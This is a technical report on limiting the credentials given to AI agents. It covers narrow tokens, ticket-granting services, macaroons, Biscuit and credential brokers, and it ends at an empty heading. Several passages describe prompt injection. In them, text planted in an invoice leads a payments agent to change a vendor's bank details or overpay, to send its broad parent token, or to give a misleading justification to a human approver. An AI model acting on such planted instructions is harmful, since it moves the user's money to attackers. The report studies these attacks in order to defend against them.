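A GitHub App is a program that organizations can install on their GitHub accounts. Its developer has a private key, which is the master credential. The app uses this key to sign a JSON Web Token (JWT), a standard format for a signed set of fields, and sends the JWT to `POST /app/installations/{id}/access_tokens`. GitHub replies with an installation token for one organization's installation of the app.

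The request can list up to 500 repositories and the permissions the token should have. The token can't exceed the access the organization granted to the app, but it gets all of that access if the request leaves out both lists. The narrowest useful token, with one permission on one repository, still covers several endpoints. For example, permission to write issues lets the holder both create and close them. The token expires after one hour, and GitHub's instructions don't include a shorter option.

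The web systems and Kerberos compare as follows:

| System | Narrowest grant | Shortest lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Kerberos | One service, unless that service enforces extra restrictions | 5 minutes under the recommended settings |
| OAuth token exchange | Whatever the issuer and API support, down to a single payment | No minimum in the standard, whose shortest example is 60 seconds |
| AWS temporary credentials | Named actions on named resources | 15 minutes |
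| AWS identity tokens | Proof of identity for one outside service | 60 seconds |
| GitHub installation tokens | One permission on one repository | 1 hour |

### A 60-second ticket for one payment

The payments agent could use a ticket that is narrower than AWS's or GitHub's if the accounting service supported one. Suppose the accounting company runs a ticket-granting service at `auth.accounts.example`. The customer's administrator deposits the master credential there, which opens all 60 endpoints, and deletes it from the agent's `.env` file. The administrator also writes a policy for the agent:

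- It may read invoices and vendors.
- It may create payments only to approved vendors, for at most 5,000 euros each.
- Each payment must match an approved purchase order.
- Payment tickets last 60 seconds.

Ana asks the agent to pay invoice 17. The agent first gets a ticket for the two `GET` endpoints and uses it to read the amount and the vendor's details. Because the whole task takes two minutes, the agent requests a payment ticket only when it is ready to pay.

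**The agent proves its identity.** The agent runs on AWS, so its runtime requests an AWS identity token that lasts 60 seconds and works only at `auth.accounts.example`. The runtime also creates a DPoP key pair. When Ana assigned the task, the company's login system gave the runtime a short-lived token that identifies her and lists this agent in the `may_act` claim. The payments API doesn't accept either token.

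**It asks for one operation.** The runtime sends both tokens to the ticket-granting service:

```text
POST /token
DPoP: PROOF_SIGNED_BY_AGENT_KEY

grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = ANA_TOKEN
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
actor_token        = AGENT_IDENTITY_TOKEN
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
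resource           = https://api.accounts.example/
authorization_details = [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "locations": ["https://api.accounts.example/payments"],
  "actions": ["POST"],
  "invoice": "17", "vendor": "V-204",
  "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1250.00"
}]
```

**The service checks its policy.** It refuses the request if any of these checks fails:

1. Both tokens have valid signatures from issuers the service trusts, have not expired, and name this service as their audience.
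2. Ana's token lists this agent in `may_act`. This check prevents an attacker from combining her token with a different agent's.
3. The DPoP proof is valid.
4. The master credential covers `POST /payments`.
5. Ana is allowed to approve this payment.
6. The agent's policy allows the vendor and amount, and they match the purchase order.

The ticket can therefore contain only what the master credential, Ana's permissions and the agent's policy all allow. If a line in the invoice leads the agent to request `PUT /vendors/204` to change the vendor's bank details, check 6 fails, even though the master credential would have allowed the request.

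**It mints the ticket.** At noon, the service writes the permitted operation into a new token, sets it to expire at 12:01:00, and signs it. The fields resemble those in Sweeney's draft, which combines token exchange, DPoP and structured permissions. Sweeney recommends a 15-minute lifetime and allows at most one hour. Those tokens can last longer partly because the agent sends each call through the server that issued them, and that server can cancel a token within a second, whereas in the payments example the agent calls the API directly.

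**The API verifies it.** The agent sends the payment at 12:00:15 with the ticket and a fresh DPoP proof. The API server makes the following checks without contacting the ticket-granting service:

| Field | Value in the ticket | What the API server checks |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` and the signature | `https://auth.accounts.example` | The signature matches this issuer's public key |
| `aud` | `https://api.accounts.example/` | The address is the server's own |
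| `iat` and `exp` | 12:00:00 and 12:01:00 | The ticket has not expired, allowing a few seconds for clock error |
| `cnf` | Fingerprint of the agent's key | The same key signed the DPoP proof, and the proof matches this request |
| `authorization_details` | `POST`, `/payments`, invoice 17, vendor V-204, 1,250.00 euros | The method, path and body all match |
| `jti` | `pay-9c41d7` | No earlier payment used this identifier |
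| `sub` and `act` | Ana and the agent | The server records both names in its log |

The server should save the `jti` value and the payment in the same database transaction. If it saved the payment first and crashed before saving the `jti` value, the ticket might work a second time. If it saved the `jti` value first, a crash before the payment was saved could leave the ticket used up with no payment made.

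A single-use ticket doesn't prevent every double payment. Suppose the server pays the vendor but its reply gets lost. The agent might request another ticket, which would have a new `jti` and pass every check in the table. The API should also refuse a second payment for invoice 17 or return the result of the first one.

### Why the location of the master credential matters

In this example, a thief who copies the agent's `.env` file doesn't get a key to the accounting service. If the agent kept the master credential and exchanged it for tickets itself, the thief could take the master credential instead. Short-lived tickets would still help if one leaked from a log or another server, but they wouldn't protect against theft from the agent's own machine.

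The same problem can arise with AWS and GitHub. An agent that has a permanent AWS key can request a 15-minute credential for each task, but an attacker can still steal the permanent key. A GitHub App's private key is more dangerous, because its holder can request tokens for every organization that has installed the app. In both systems, the credential used to request the narrow tokens should be on a different machine from the agent.

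Even after the master credential is moved off the agent's machine, an attacker who controls the machine can ask AWS for new identity tokens and use them to request tickets, although the agent's policy limits what those tickets can do. In the design Sweeney describes, a separate server holds the credentials, but the agent still has its own private key for logging in to that server. A thief who copied the key could log in as the agent and request any access the user had approved in advance, so Sweeney's claim that a compromised agent has nothing to steal goes too far.

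### Stolen and forged Kerberos tickets

Kerberos has had these problems for decades. After login, Ana's computer doesn't need her password, but it has to keep the ticket-granting ticket and its session key. An attacker who copies both can request service tickets in Ana's name until the ticket-granting ticket expires, which may take a day, or a week if it is renewable. Once someone reports the theft, the ticket-granting server can refuse to issue more service tickets, but the attacker's existing ones keep working until they expire because services accept them without contacting the key distribution center.

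Stealing the ticket-granting server's key is much worse. The server accepts a ticket-granting ticket if its key decrypts the ticket and the contents are valid, even if it has no record of issuing it. Anyone who has the key can therefore forge a ticket in any user's name, including an administrator's, and choose the expiry time. Security engineers call this forgery a golden ticket, and attackers have used golden tickets to keep control of Windows networks after a break-in. Changing the user's password doesn't help, because the forger never needed it. Administrators have to replace the ticket-granting server's key.

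Neuman and colleagues warn that a breach of the central server compromises every service that relies on it. A ticket-granting service for agents has the same weakness. It may save hundreds of agents from storing master credentials, but an attacker who breaks into it could get all of those credentials at once. Its operator can at least concentrate security work on that one system. Kerberos assumes that the central server is on a physically secure machine.

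The signing key is a separate risk from the stored master credentials. A thief with the accounting company's signing key could create valid tickets for any customer and any endpoint without passing any policy checks. The API servers don't have this key, because they need only the public key to check signatures. This is safer than Kerberos, where each service shares a secret key with the center, and anyone who steals that key can forge tickets for that service.

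If someone steals the signing key, forged tickets will keep working even after the customers' master credentials are revoked. The accounting company has to make every API server stop trusting the old public key, which also cancels all genuine tickets. Since those last only 60 seconds, agents can request replacements signed with the new key and lose very little work.

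## Can an agent narrow a token itself, without asking the issuer?

An agent can narrow a token itself if the token's format allows it. Two such formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, let any holder add a restriction without contacting anyone, which creates a new valid token that can do less than the original and never more. Security engineers call this attenuation. Both are capability tokens, meaning they list what the holder may do, and the server doesn't need to know who the holder is. Any change to an ordinary signed token breaks its signature, so its holder has to ask the issuer for a narrower one.

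### How a macaroon works

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, described a token with an identifier, a list of caveats and one signature. A caveat is a condition that the request must meet, such as "the method is `GET`". The signature comes from a chain of HMACs, the keyed codes that AWS also uses to sign requests. The issuer starts with a secret root key, K, and uses each result as the key for the next step:

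```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, caveat 1)
s2 = HMAC(s1, caveat 2)
s3 = HMAC(s2, caveat 3)
```

The finished token contains the identifier, the three caveats and only the last signature, s3. To add a fourth caveat, the holder computes HMAC(s3, caveat 4) and replaces s3 with the result. This doesn't require K or any other secret beyond the token itself.

A holder can't practically remove a caveat. Dropping caveat 3 would require s2, and computing s2 from s3 would mean inverting HMAC. Editing a caveat also fails, because the signature would no longer match.

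When a request arrives, the issuer uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the whole chain and compares the result with the signature in the token. It then checks every caveat against the request and refuses the request unless all of them hold. If a token already has a limit of 1,250 euros, adding a caveat that allows a million euros has no effect. The issuer also refuses a request if it doesn't recognize one of the caveats, because it accepts only conditions that it has found to be true.

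López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, proved that this construction is secure if nobody without the key can distinguish HMAC's output from random values. Under that assumption, an attacker who collects as many macaroons as they like, including several versions of the same one, has a negligible chance of producing a valid macaroon that isn't a narrowed copy of one they already have. The proof therefore covers attempts to strip off a caveat.

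### Narrowing a payment token

Suppose the accounting service gives the payments agent a macaroon for all 60 endpoints. To pay invoice 17, the agent's runtime adds four caveats:

```text
method = POST
path = /payments
amount_eur <= 1250.00
time < 2026-12-05T12:01:00Z
```

The runtime sends this narrowed macaroon with the payment. The table compares the correct request with one in which planted text has led the agent to add a zero to the amount:

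| Caveat | 1,250.00 euros at 12:00:15 | 12,500.00 euros at 12:00:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Method is `POST` | True | True |
| Path is `/payments` | True | True |
| At most 1,250.00 euros | True | False |
| Before 12:01:00 | True | True |
| Result | Accepted | Refused |

A request to change a vendor's bank details with `PUT /vendors/204` would fail the first two checks. But a payment of 1,250 euros to the wrong vendor would pass all four, so the runtime should also add a caveat restricting the vendor. The token would also work repeatedly until 12:01 unless the server kept a record of used tokens.

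Caveats only remove permissions, so a macaroon without any gives its holder everything the service offers, including endpoints added later. If the accounting company adds a 61st endpoint, every old macaroon that has no limit on methods or paths will cover it. To prevent this, Birgisson and colleagues suggest refusing new operations to old tokens, or adding to each token a caveat that names the API version.

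### Caveats that another server checks

Some conditions depend on facts that the API server doesn't have. For example, the company may want to allow a payment only if its purchasing system has approved the order, but the accounting service has no connection to that system. Macaroons handle this with a third-party caveat:

1. A company server, which hands macaroons to the agent, creates a random key, R.
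2. It adds a caveat that contains two encrypted copies of R. Only the purchasing system can read the first copy, which comes with the condition "order 881 is approved". The server encrypts the second copy with the macaroon's current signature, so the accounting service can recover it while recomputing the chain.
3. The agent sends the first copy to the purchasing system, which checks the order and creates a second macaroon with R as its root key. This discharge macaroon proves that the condition holds. The purchasing system can add its own caveats, such as a 30-second expiry.
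4. The agent's software hashes the two macaroons' signatures together, which ties the discharge to this payment. Otherwise, a malicious server that received the discharge could reuse it elsewhere.
5. The accounting service decrypts R and uses it to verify the discharge.

The accounting service never learns the condition. The agent must not create R itself, because anyone who knows R can forge the discharge without contacting the purchasing system.

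The same method can make a leaked token less useful. In *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, the hosting company Fly.io describes customer tokens that work only with a discharge from its login service.

### What Biscuit changes

A server needs the root key to check a macaroon, and anyone with the root key can create any macaroon. If the accounting company runs 40 API servers that all check macaroons, an attacker who breaks into one of them can forge tokens for every customer whose root key is stored on it. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) confirmed this weakness in a prototype that passes authority between agents. A program that held the shared HMAC key could change the stated authority and still produce valid evidence for it.

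Biscuit replaces the shared key with public-key signatures. The cloud company Clever Cloud introduced the format, which is now a project of the Eclipse Foundation. According to Biscuit's specification, a token consists of blocks, and the chain works as follows:

1. The issuer has a root key pair. It generates a second key pair at random and uses the root private key to sign the first block, which lists the permissions, together with the second public key. The token also contains the second private key.
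2. To narrow the token, the holder generates a third key pair and writes a block of restrictions. The holder signs this block and the third public key with the second private key. The new token contains the third private key instead of the second.
3. An API server uses the root public key to check the first signature, the second public key to check the next one, and so on. Finally, it checks that the private key in the token matches the last public key.

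Someone who receives only the narrowed token can't replace its last block, because that would require the second private key. A holder can seal a token by replacing the last private key with a final signature, so that nobody can add more blocks. API servers store only the root public key, so an attacker who breaks into one can't forge tokens.

The other change concerns the caveats. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that a macaroon's caveat is just a string of bytes, so each service has to design its own way to write and test conditions. Biscuit provides a version of Datalog, a small logic language made of facts and rules. The payment limits might look like this:

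```text
check if operation("POST"), resource("/payments");
check if amount_cents($a), $a <= 125000;
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-05T12:01:00Z;
```

The API server supplies facts about the request, such as `amount_cents(125000)`, and the logic engine tests whether they satisfy every check. Amounts are in cents because the language has no decimal numbers. The token and the server must use the same names for facts. If the server doesn't supply an `amount_cents` fact, the second check fails and the server refuses the request.

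A dishonest holder might add a block with a new permission, such as the right to change vendors. By default this has no effect, because the server's own rules use only facts from the first block and from the server itself. When a check needs a fact from elsewhere, such as the purchasing system's approval, it can specify the public key that must have signed the block containing that fact. The purchasing system can sign that block without seeing the rest of the token.

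Birgisson and colleagues also considered a public-key design, but creating each new RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds on their test server. Biscuit uses newer, much faster signatures. In an example from Biscuit's library documentation, a token grows from 249 to 385 bytes when the holder adds a restriction.

### The parent token keeps working

Adding a caveat creates a new token and leaves the original valid, so narrowing protects only the copy that the agent sends or passes on. An agent that keeps the broad original is as exposed as one that keeps a master credential, because a thief who copies its files can call all 60 endpoints.

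Misuse raises the same problem, because an attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection has no reason to let it add the caveat that would block the attack. If the model can choose which token to send, the attacker can make it send the parent. As with AWS session policies, the solution is to have a separate program hold the parent and give the agent only narrowed copies. The agent could also delete the parent after narrowing it, but it would then need a new one for the next task.

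A narrowed macaroon or Biscuit is normally still a bearer token. Birgisson and colleagues describe a caveat that requires the holder to sign a message with a particular private key, which makes the token sender-constrained, like one that uses DPoP.

### From a main agent to a sub-agent

Narrowing is most useful when one agent hands part of its work to another. The payments agent could give a sub-agent a one-minute token for `GET /invoices/17` and ask it to read that invoice. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay someone, the sub-agent's token won't authorize the payment. The sub-agent could still report a false amount to the payments agent, which has permission to pay.

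Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, turns this kind of handoff into a full protocol, the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses Biscuit tokens for chains of agents. One of its examples follows a research task:

1. The user's system signs the first block. It permits a search tool and an email tool, sets a budget of 5 dollars, allows at most three handoffs and expires after 30 minutes.
2. The main agent adds a block that names a research agent and reduces the permissions to the search tool and 1 dollar. The block must also give a reason, in this case a query about climate policy.
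3. The research agent sends the token to the search server with its request. The server looks up the user's system to get its public key, checks the signatures, and checks that every block permits the search.
4. The research agent can add a final block that records a hash of the result and the cost. By default nobody else verifies this report.

If the research agent tried to send an email, the server would refuse, even though the user's system had permitted email in the first block.

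The budget is a weak control because it is only a ceiling written into each token, and the token doesn't record how much has been spent. The main agent could give ten research agents 5 dollars each, and all ten tokens would be valid because none has a larger budget than its parent. The server checks only that the budget isn't negative. Prakash leaves limiting total spending to the software that runs the agents.

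### The 600 attack trials

Prakash tested the protocol with 100 trials of each of six attacks and compared it with an ordinary signed JWT:

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool that the token doesn't permit | Refused | Refused |
| Handing the task on too many times | Refused | Accepted |
| Using an expired token | Refused | Refused |
| Presenting a token signed with the wrong key | Refused | Refused |
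| Handing the task on without giving a reason | Refused | Accepted |
| Altering the token | Refused | Refused |

AIP rejected all 600 attempts, the ordinary JWT rejected 400, and a setup with no signatures rejected none. This is good evidence that the code works as Prakash designed it to, but it is weaker than the number 600 suggests, because repeating an attack 100 times against a fixed set of checks reveals little more than trying it once. The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that only AIP has, and an agent can satisfy the second of those rules by writing any word as its reason. The trials also left out the harder cases. Prakash says that the token alone doesn't stop an attacker from replaying it before it expires, and that it can't stop an agent from using a permitted tool for a harmful purpose.

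Donno and colleagues' prototype refused 14 of 15 attacks. A separate test of the handoff showed that nothing checked whether the authority passed on was narrower in meaning than the authority received. Valid signatures prove who wrote each link, but the server must also compare the permissions.

AIP's speed results are encouraging. After five handoffs, a server took 0.45 milliseconds to check the token with the Python version and 0.75 milliseconds with the Rust version. Each handoff added 340 to 380 bytes. In ten runs of a task with two calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, narrowing and checking the tokens took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2.75 seconds, or less than 0.1%. But Prakash ran everything on one computer. On a real network, a server without a saved copy of the issuer's public key would probably spend longer downloading it than checking the token.

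The logic language could also let an attacker keep a server's processor busy by sending a token with complicated rules. AIP caps evaluation at 1,000 steps and recommends four fixed templates that cover the tool, budget, number of handoffs and expiry time. *InterSAGE* (2026), a later protocol, does not use Datalog. It computes each new token's permissions as the intersection of two sets.

### A travel budget that shrinks

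Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) proposed a related design in September in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*. In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a $5,000 budget for a trip to Paris. Atlas can reserve flights and hotels but can't pay for them. It gives a flight agent called Skyway a token to hold seats worth up to $1,500. Each token is a signed JWT tied to one agent's identity and linked to the token it came from. The airline can verify Skyway's identity by asking it to sign a random string, and can check that each grant in the chain is narrower than the one before.

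Once the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes the reservation tokens and issues new ones that allow exact payments. These require a new grant from the user, because narrowing Atlas's original token can't turn permission to reserve into permission to buy.

The design also addresses the problem of the parent token by keeping the private keys in a separate program, the credential wallet, where the language model can't read them. As with the authenticator in Ganesan's design, an attacker who controls the model could still request anything the rules permit.

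Revocation is harder. The user can cancel Atlas's token as an emergency stop, but the airline and the hotel then have to find out. Subramanian and Sengupta give three options:

- Tokens last about five minutes, and agents must renew them. A canceled agent could keep working until its current token expired.
- The service checks every earlier token in the chain at each use. This takes longer as the chain grows.
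- The issuer publishes a compact cryptographic summary of all valid tokens for services to check against. This requires more complex cryptography.

They conclude that an online check is usually worth the delay, though the check gives up some of the independence that makes local narrowing attractive. The proposal includes no measurements. Like OAuth's structured permissions, it leaves each service to decide what counts as narrower.

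### Narrowing locally or asking a central service

Local narrowing is fast because it doesn't use the network. In Birgisson and colleagues' Python tests, adding a caveat took 0.055 milliseconds and verifying a macaroon took 0.096. They argue that the delay in asking an issuer leads developers to grant too much access. With OAuth, to share one image at a time, a photo site would need a separate token and a series of web redirects for each image. Developers may instead hand out a token that can read every photo for an hour. Developers of an agent that makes hundreds of calls have the same reason to ask for one broad token.

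A central service has better information. The ticket-granting service in the payments example could check at the moment of payment whether a vendor was still approved, and could add up what all the agents had spent. Someone who narrows a token locally can only restrict it further.

| | Local narrowing | Asking a central service |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for each new token | Often under a millisecond | At least one network round trip |
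| If the central service is down | Agents can keep narrowing the tokens they have | Agents can't get new tickets |
| Policy | Set in the first token, unless the API or a third party adds checks | Checked against current facts for each ticket |
| Total spending by several agents | Only the API can count it | The service can approve or refuse based on a running total |
| Record of grants | Only tokens that reach a server | Every ticket, including unused ones |

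The local formats also differ in what they record. A macaroon doesn't show who added each caveat, while an AIP token lists the agents in each handoff.

Another argument for a central service is that agents can garble the user's limits as they pass a task along. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, compares the two approaches. In the centralized design, a separate authorization component builds a policy from the user's original request and checks every call against it. If the main agent doesn't tell a sub-agent about a limit, the component still enforces it. In the chained design, each agent passes on a narrowed version of the policy it received.

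Several recent proposals combine the two approaches. In *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, a draft by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a central server issues the first token, and clients can then derive narrower ones without contacting it. Each new token is tied to the next client's private key, so a thief can't use a stolen token without that key. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) adds limits on tools and their arguments, and another draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), adds lists of revoked tokens. All three differ from token exchange, in which the authorization server must issue every new token. *AGENTCAP* (2026) keeps more central control by requiring a policy rule for each handoff and checking for revocation at every link.

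For the payments agent, it makes sense to combine local narrowing with central issuance. The ticket-granting service could issue a two-minute token for reading invoices and vendors, and the main agent could narrow it to a single invoice before giving it to a sub-agent. The payment should still require a fresh ticket from the central service, because a local caveat can't show whether another agent has already paid the bill.

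## What can be done when an API accepts only a long-lived key?

When an API accepts only a long-lived key, its customers can put a credential broker between the agent and the API. The broker holds the key and enforces limits the API doesn't offer. Customers of many services need such a broker. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) notes that API keys, GitHub's personal access tokens and most tokens for business web applications are bearer tokens.

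Suppose the accounting service has no ticket-granting service and can't read macaroons. It issues one API key, which gives access to all 60 endpoints. The company can't restrict the key's access, but it can avoid giving the key to the payments agent.

### A proxy that adds the key

One kind of broker is a proxy, a server that receives the agent's requests and forwards them. Paying invoice 17 would take four steps:

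1. The agent's software sends `POST /payments` to the proxy, with a placeholder where the key would normally go.
2. The proxy identifies the agent and checks the method, path and body against that agent's policy.
3. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request to the accounting service.
4. It returns the service's reply to the agent.

The proxy can refuse `PUT /vendors/204` even though the key would permit it. TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, built a broker that uses placeholders this way. Its engineers assume that an attacker will eventually break out of the agent's sandbox, so they keep the key outside it.

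Hiding the key restricts the agent only if the proxy also checks what each request does. In the healthcare system that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, a separate container beside each agent holds the keys and limits the rate, destination and size of requests. Those three limits wouldn't stop the payments agent from changing a vendor's bank details, since that takes one small request to a permitted server.

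*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype with finer checks. The agent first asks a broker on the same machine for permission to use one method, host and path, with a body that follows a set format. The broker returns a handle, which is a reference to that permission, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. On each call, the broker compares the request with the permission and rejects any login header the agent supplies. It adds the key only after these checks. The broker also asks the operating system which process is calling, so a stolen handle doesn't work from another program. The format check can require a payment amount to be a number, but the broker needs another rule to check whether the company owes that amount.

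In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether code in an agent's sandbox could find a key behind their own company's proxy. They searched 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations, and sent requests to three websites that echo back whatever they receive. A call to GitHub succeeded, but the key didn't appear in the variables, the files or the websites' responses. All 16 probes met the security outcome they had set in advance, but the test was small and didn't cover redirects, which an attacker might use to make a proxy send the key to the wrong server.

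One connection was secure but failed because the proxy put the key in a header, while the service expected it in the URL's query string. Kenney and colleagues also scored several threats before and after adding the proxy, on a scale up to 25. In their judgment, the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a key with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, since storing a key in a vault doesn't change what the key can do.

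### Hartman's three models

In the Credential Broker for Agents draft, Hartman calls the proxy Model A and describes two alternatives. In Model B, the broker uses the master credential to obtain a short-lived token from the service, as AWS and GitHub allow, and the agent calls the service directly with that token. In Model C, the broker gives the agent the real key and schedules it to be revoked when the task ends or at a fixed time.

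| | Model A: proxy | Model B: minting | Model C: real key, revoked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A session token for the broker | A short-lived token for the service | The real key |
| Works if the API accepts only long-lived keys | Yes | No | Yes, if the broker can revoke them |
| Added delay | An extra network hop on every call | One request per token | One request per key |
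| If the broker fails | Calls stop at once | Calls stop as tokens expire | The key may stay valid indefinitely |

If Model B's tokens last 60 seconds, an outage at the broker would stop every agent within about a minute, though Hartman lists only the proxy as a single point of failure. Model C is the weakest of the three, and Hartman advises against it for new integrations. A thief who copies the key during the task can use all 60 endpoints until the broker revokes it, and revoking it also stops any other agent that shares the key.

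Hartman recommends Model B wherever a service supports it and uses the proxy for the rest. Posta, whose employer sells a proxy, thinks most companies should do the reverse. Few services check DPoP proofs, so a minted token is usually still a bearer token. A company often can't mint a token for a particular user on GitHub, Slack, Salesforce or Jira, because the user has to approve access in a browser, and something then has to store the token. A newer method lets the company's login system approve access instead, which removes the browser step but still leaves a token to store.

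Red Hat's *The last mile* recommends enforcing limits at the service itself where possible, as AWS does with session policies, because the customer then has less software to trust. This makes sense for services that can issue narrow tokens, though a proxy can still add finer limits, such as letting an agent create GitHub issues but not close them. Minting isn't an option for the accounting service in this example, so the choice is between Models A and C, and the proxy is much safer.

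### Who decides and who holds the keys

Hartman divides the broker into two programs. The policy decision point approves or refuses requests and has no access to credentials. The credential delivery point can fetch credentials from the vault, but acts only on an approval that the decision point has signed. Each request from an agent includes a signed form, which for the payments agent might contain:

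```json
{
  "target": {
    "service": "accounting",
    "action": "POST /payments",
    "resource": "invoice 17"
  },
  "justification": { "description": "Pay an approved supplier invoice" },
  "ttl_seconds": 60
}
```

The decision point verifies the agent's identity, compares the operation with its policy, and checks whether the request fits the agent's past behavior. It approves routine requests automatically. It sends moderately risky ones to a person and refuses them if nobody answers within a time limit, which is five minutes by default. For high-risk requests, the approver must also pass multi-factor authentication.

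The decision point must ignore the agent's justification for its request, because an agent under prompt injection can give any reason and an attacker can refine the wording until it works. The broker records the justification only so that investigators can reconstruct events later. An attacker could still mislead a busy employee at the draft's approval step, where the human approver sees the justification. Hartman overlooks this step when concluding that the risk is removed entirely if developers follow the draft.

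The division offers only limited protection. An attacker who controls the delivery point can read the keys, so they don't need approvals. An attacker who controls the decision point gets no keys but can approve anything a compromised agent requests. The main benefit is that the program that interprets agents' requests, which attackers can influence, holds no secrets.

Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an agent that reads performance data from AWS, queries a database, files a Jira ticket and sends a Slack message. Without a broker, the agent holds four long-lived credentials. Hartman is too optimistic in saying that, with a broker, an attacker who takes over the agent during the first step finds only a read-only AWS token that expires within 60 seconds. AWS's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, and the attacker can make the agent request the other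 three credentials. The broker will probably approve those requests if they look like the agent's normal work.

### Proving identity without a stored secret

A broker has to know which agent is calling. If the agent proved this with a stored password, a thief could steal the password instead of the API key. Workload identity avoids the problem by having the platform vouch for the program. The main open standard for this is the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), and a common implementation is SPIRE. The process works as follows:

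1. A SPIRE helper program runs on each machine and proves to a central server which machine it is on.
2. The AI agent's software connects to the helper and asks for an identity. It doesn't present a password, and SPIFFE's specification forbids the helper from requiring one.
3. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, or asks the system that manages the company's containers. It compares the answer with a list that an administrator has registered.
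4. If they match, the helper returns a short-lived certificate and private key, or a signed token. Either one contains a name such as `spiffe://company.example/agent/payments`.

In Hartman's design, this identity lasts one hour by default, and the agent must then go through the checks again. Some services already accept SPIFFE identities. According to *AI Identity* (2026), version 1.21 of HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, lets an agent exchange its identity document for access to the vault. Anthropic accepts SPIFFE tokens for access to its Claude API, so an agent can call the model without a stored API key.

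A broker can use workload identity to determine which program is calling, but not whether someone has misled that program. The payments agent has the same identity before and after it reads a malicious invoice. Sweeney points out that an agent's credential also stays valid if its operator switches to a different language model, and that an agent's own statement about which model it runs isn't proof.

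### Three drafts, none of them a standard

Each version of an Internet-Draft expires after at most six months. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) may adopt a draft, which means that the group will develop it further but doesn't make it a standard. The three drafts most relevant to brokers have reached different stages:

| Draft | Standing | What holds the credential for the outside service |
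|---|---|---|
| Hartman, March 2026 | Individual draft with one version, which expired on September 30 | The broker, except in Models B and C |
| Kasselman and colleagues, July 2026 | Adopted by a working group, which replaced it with its own version in September | The agent's software, but never the language model |
| Sweeney, July 2026 | Individual draft, which expires on January 29, 2027 | A central delegation server |

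The second draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, is the furthest along, and a group that works on workload identity has adopted it. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, argue in it that existing standards already cover most of what agents need. Each agent gets one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE name, and uses its identity credentials to obtain OAuth tokens. Only the authorization server can grant access, so a user clicking "approve" in the agent's own interface isn't enough.

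Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern, but their draft offers little help when a service accepts nothing else. Exchanging an agent's identity for a token works only if some server can issue a token that the service accepts. A company could use their draft to identify agents to its broker, then follow Hartman's draft for the broker's next steps. Hartman sees the two drafts as complementary.

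Sweeney's draft is closer to a complete version of Model A, because every call goes through the server that stores the credentials. When a user cancels an agent's token, the server must also cancel any tokens derived from it within five seconds. Unlike SPIFFE, this design doesn't require an administrator to register agents. Each agent creates its own key pair, and the server must accept keys it hasn't seen before. A new key doesn't identify who runs the agent, so security depends on what the user approves.

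### Every key in one place

The main objection to brokers is that a single break-in could expose every key. Hartman calls the delivery point the most valuable target in the design and rates its compromise as critical. The draft cites the LiteLLM compromise as a reason to use a broker, but LiteLLM was itself a gateway that stored keys for other programs.

The security tradeoff of using a broker depends on what it replaces. If 100 agents each hold the same ten keys, an attacker can steal all ten by breaking into the least secure agent, so moving the keys to one well-protected server is a clear improvement. If each agent holds only one key of its own, a broker limits the damage from a compromised agent but becomes a much more valuable target itself, because it holds every agent's key.

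Supporters of brokers have three main replies, the first of which is isolation. Hartman's delivery point has no command shell and limited network access, and it erases each key from memory after use. The draft describes the remaining risk as the brief time a key is in memory. But an attacker who controls the delivery point might also be able to use its vault access to fetch more keys.

The second option is to keep the key in secure hardware, as Ganesan's Agent Authenticator does with its signing keys. An ordinary API key can't stay inside the hardware, because the broker has to read it and send it to the service with each call. The hardware can protect only the stored copy.

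Posta compares three ways to store a master encryption key that protects all the other credentials:

| Where the master encryption key is | What an attacker who controls the credential store can read |
|---|---|
| In the same cluster of machines as the store | Everything, including offline after losing access to the store |
| In AWS's key management service | Everything while the attack lasts, with a log entry for each decryption |
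| In AWS's service, with a second program that must authorize each decryption | Only the credentials that current requests need |

In the third design, when a request needs Ana's GitHub token, the second program checks Ana's login token and a signed proof from the gateway that the request is new. It then lets the store decrypt only Ana's GitHub entry. The second program holds no encrypted data, so an attacker has to break into both programs to decrypt everything at will. But an attacker who stays in the store can still copy each key as requests use it. Within a week, the attacker could have most of the keys in regular use, and the long-lived ones would keep working after the company removed the attacker.

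The third reply is that a broker can be small. A small program has fewer bugs and uses fewer outside packages that an attacker could tamper with. Jin and colleagues' design requires trust in only the operating system, the broker, its policy engine, the secret store and the audit log. They also propose running the most sensitive parts in an enclave, a section of the processor that other software on the machine can't read. But, as Hartman acknowledges, a proxy has to parse the request format of every API it limits. Finer limits on more services therefore require more code.

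These replies make a strong case for a small broker with a separately guarded key store, but they don't support moving keys into a large general-purpose gateway that also holds its own master encryption key.

### Ways around the broker

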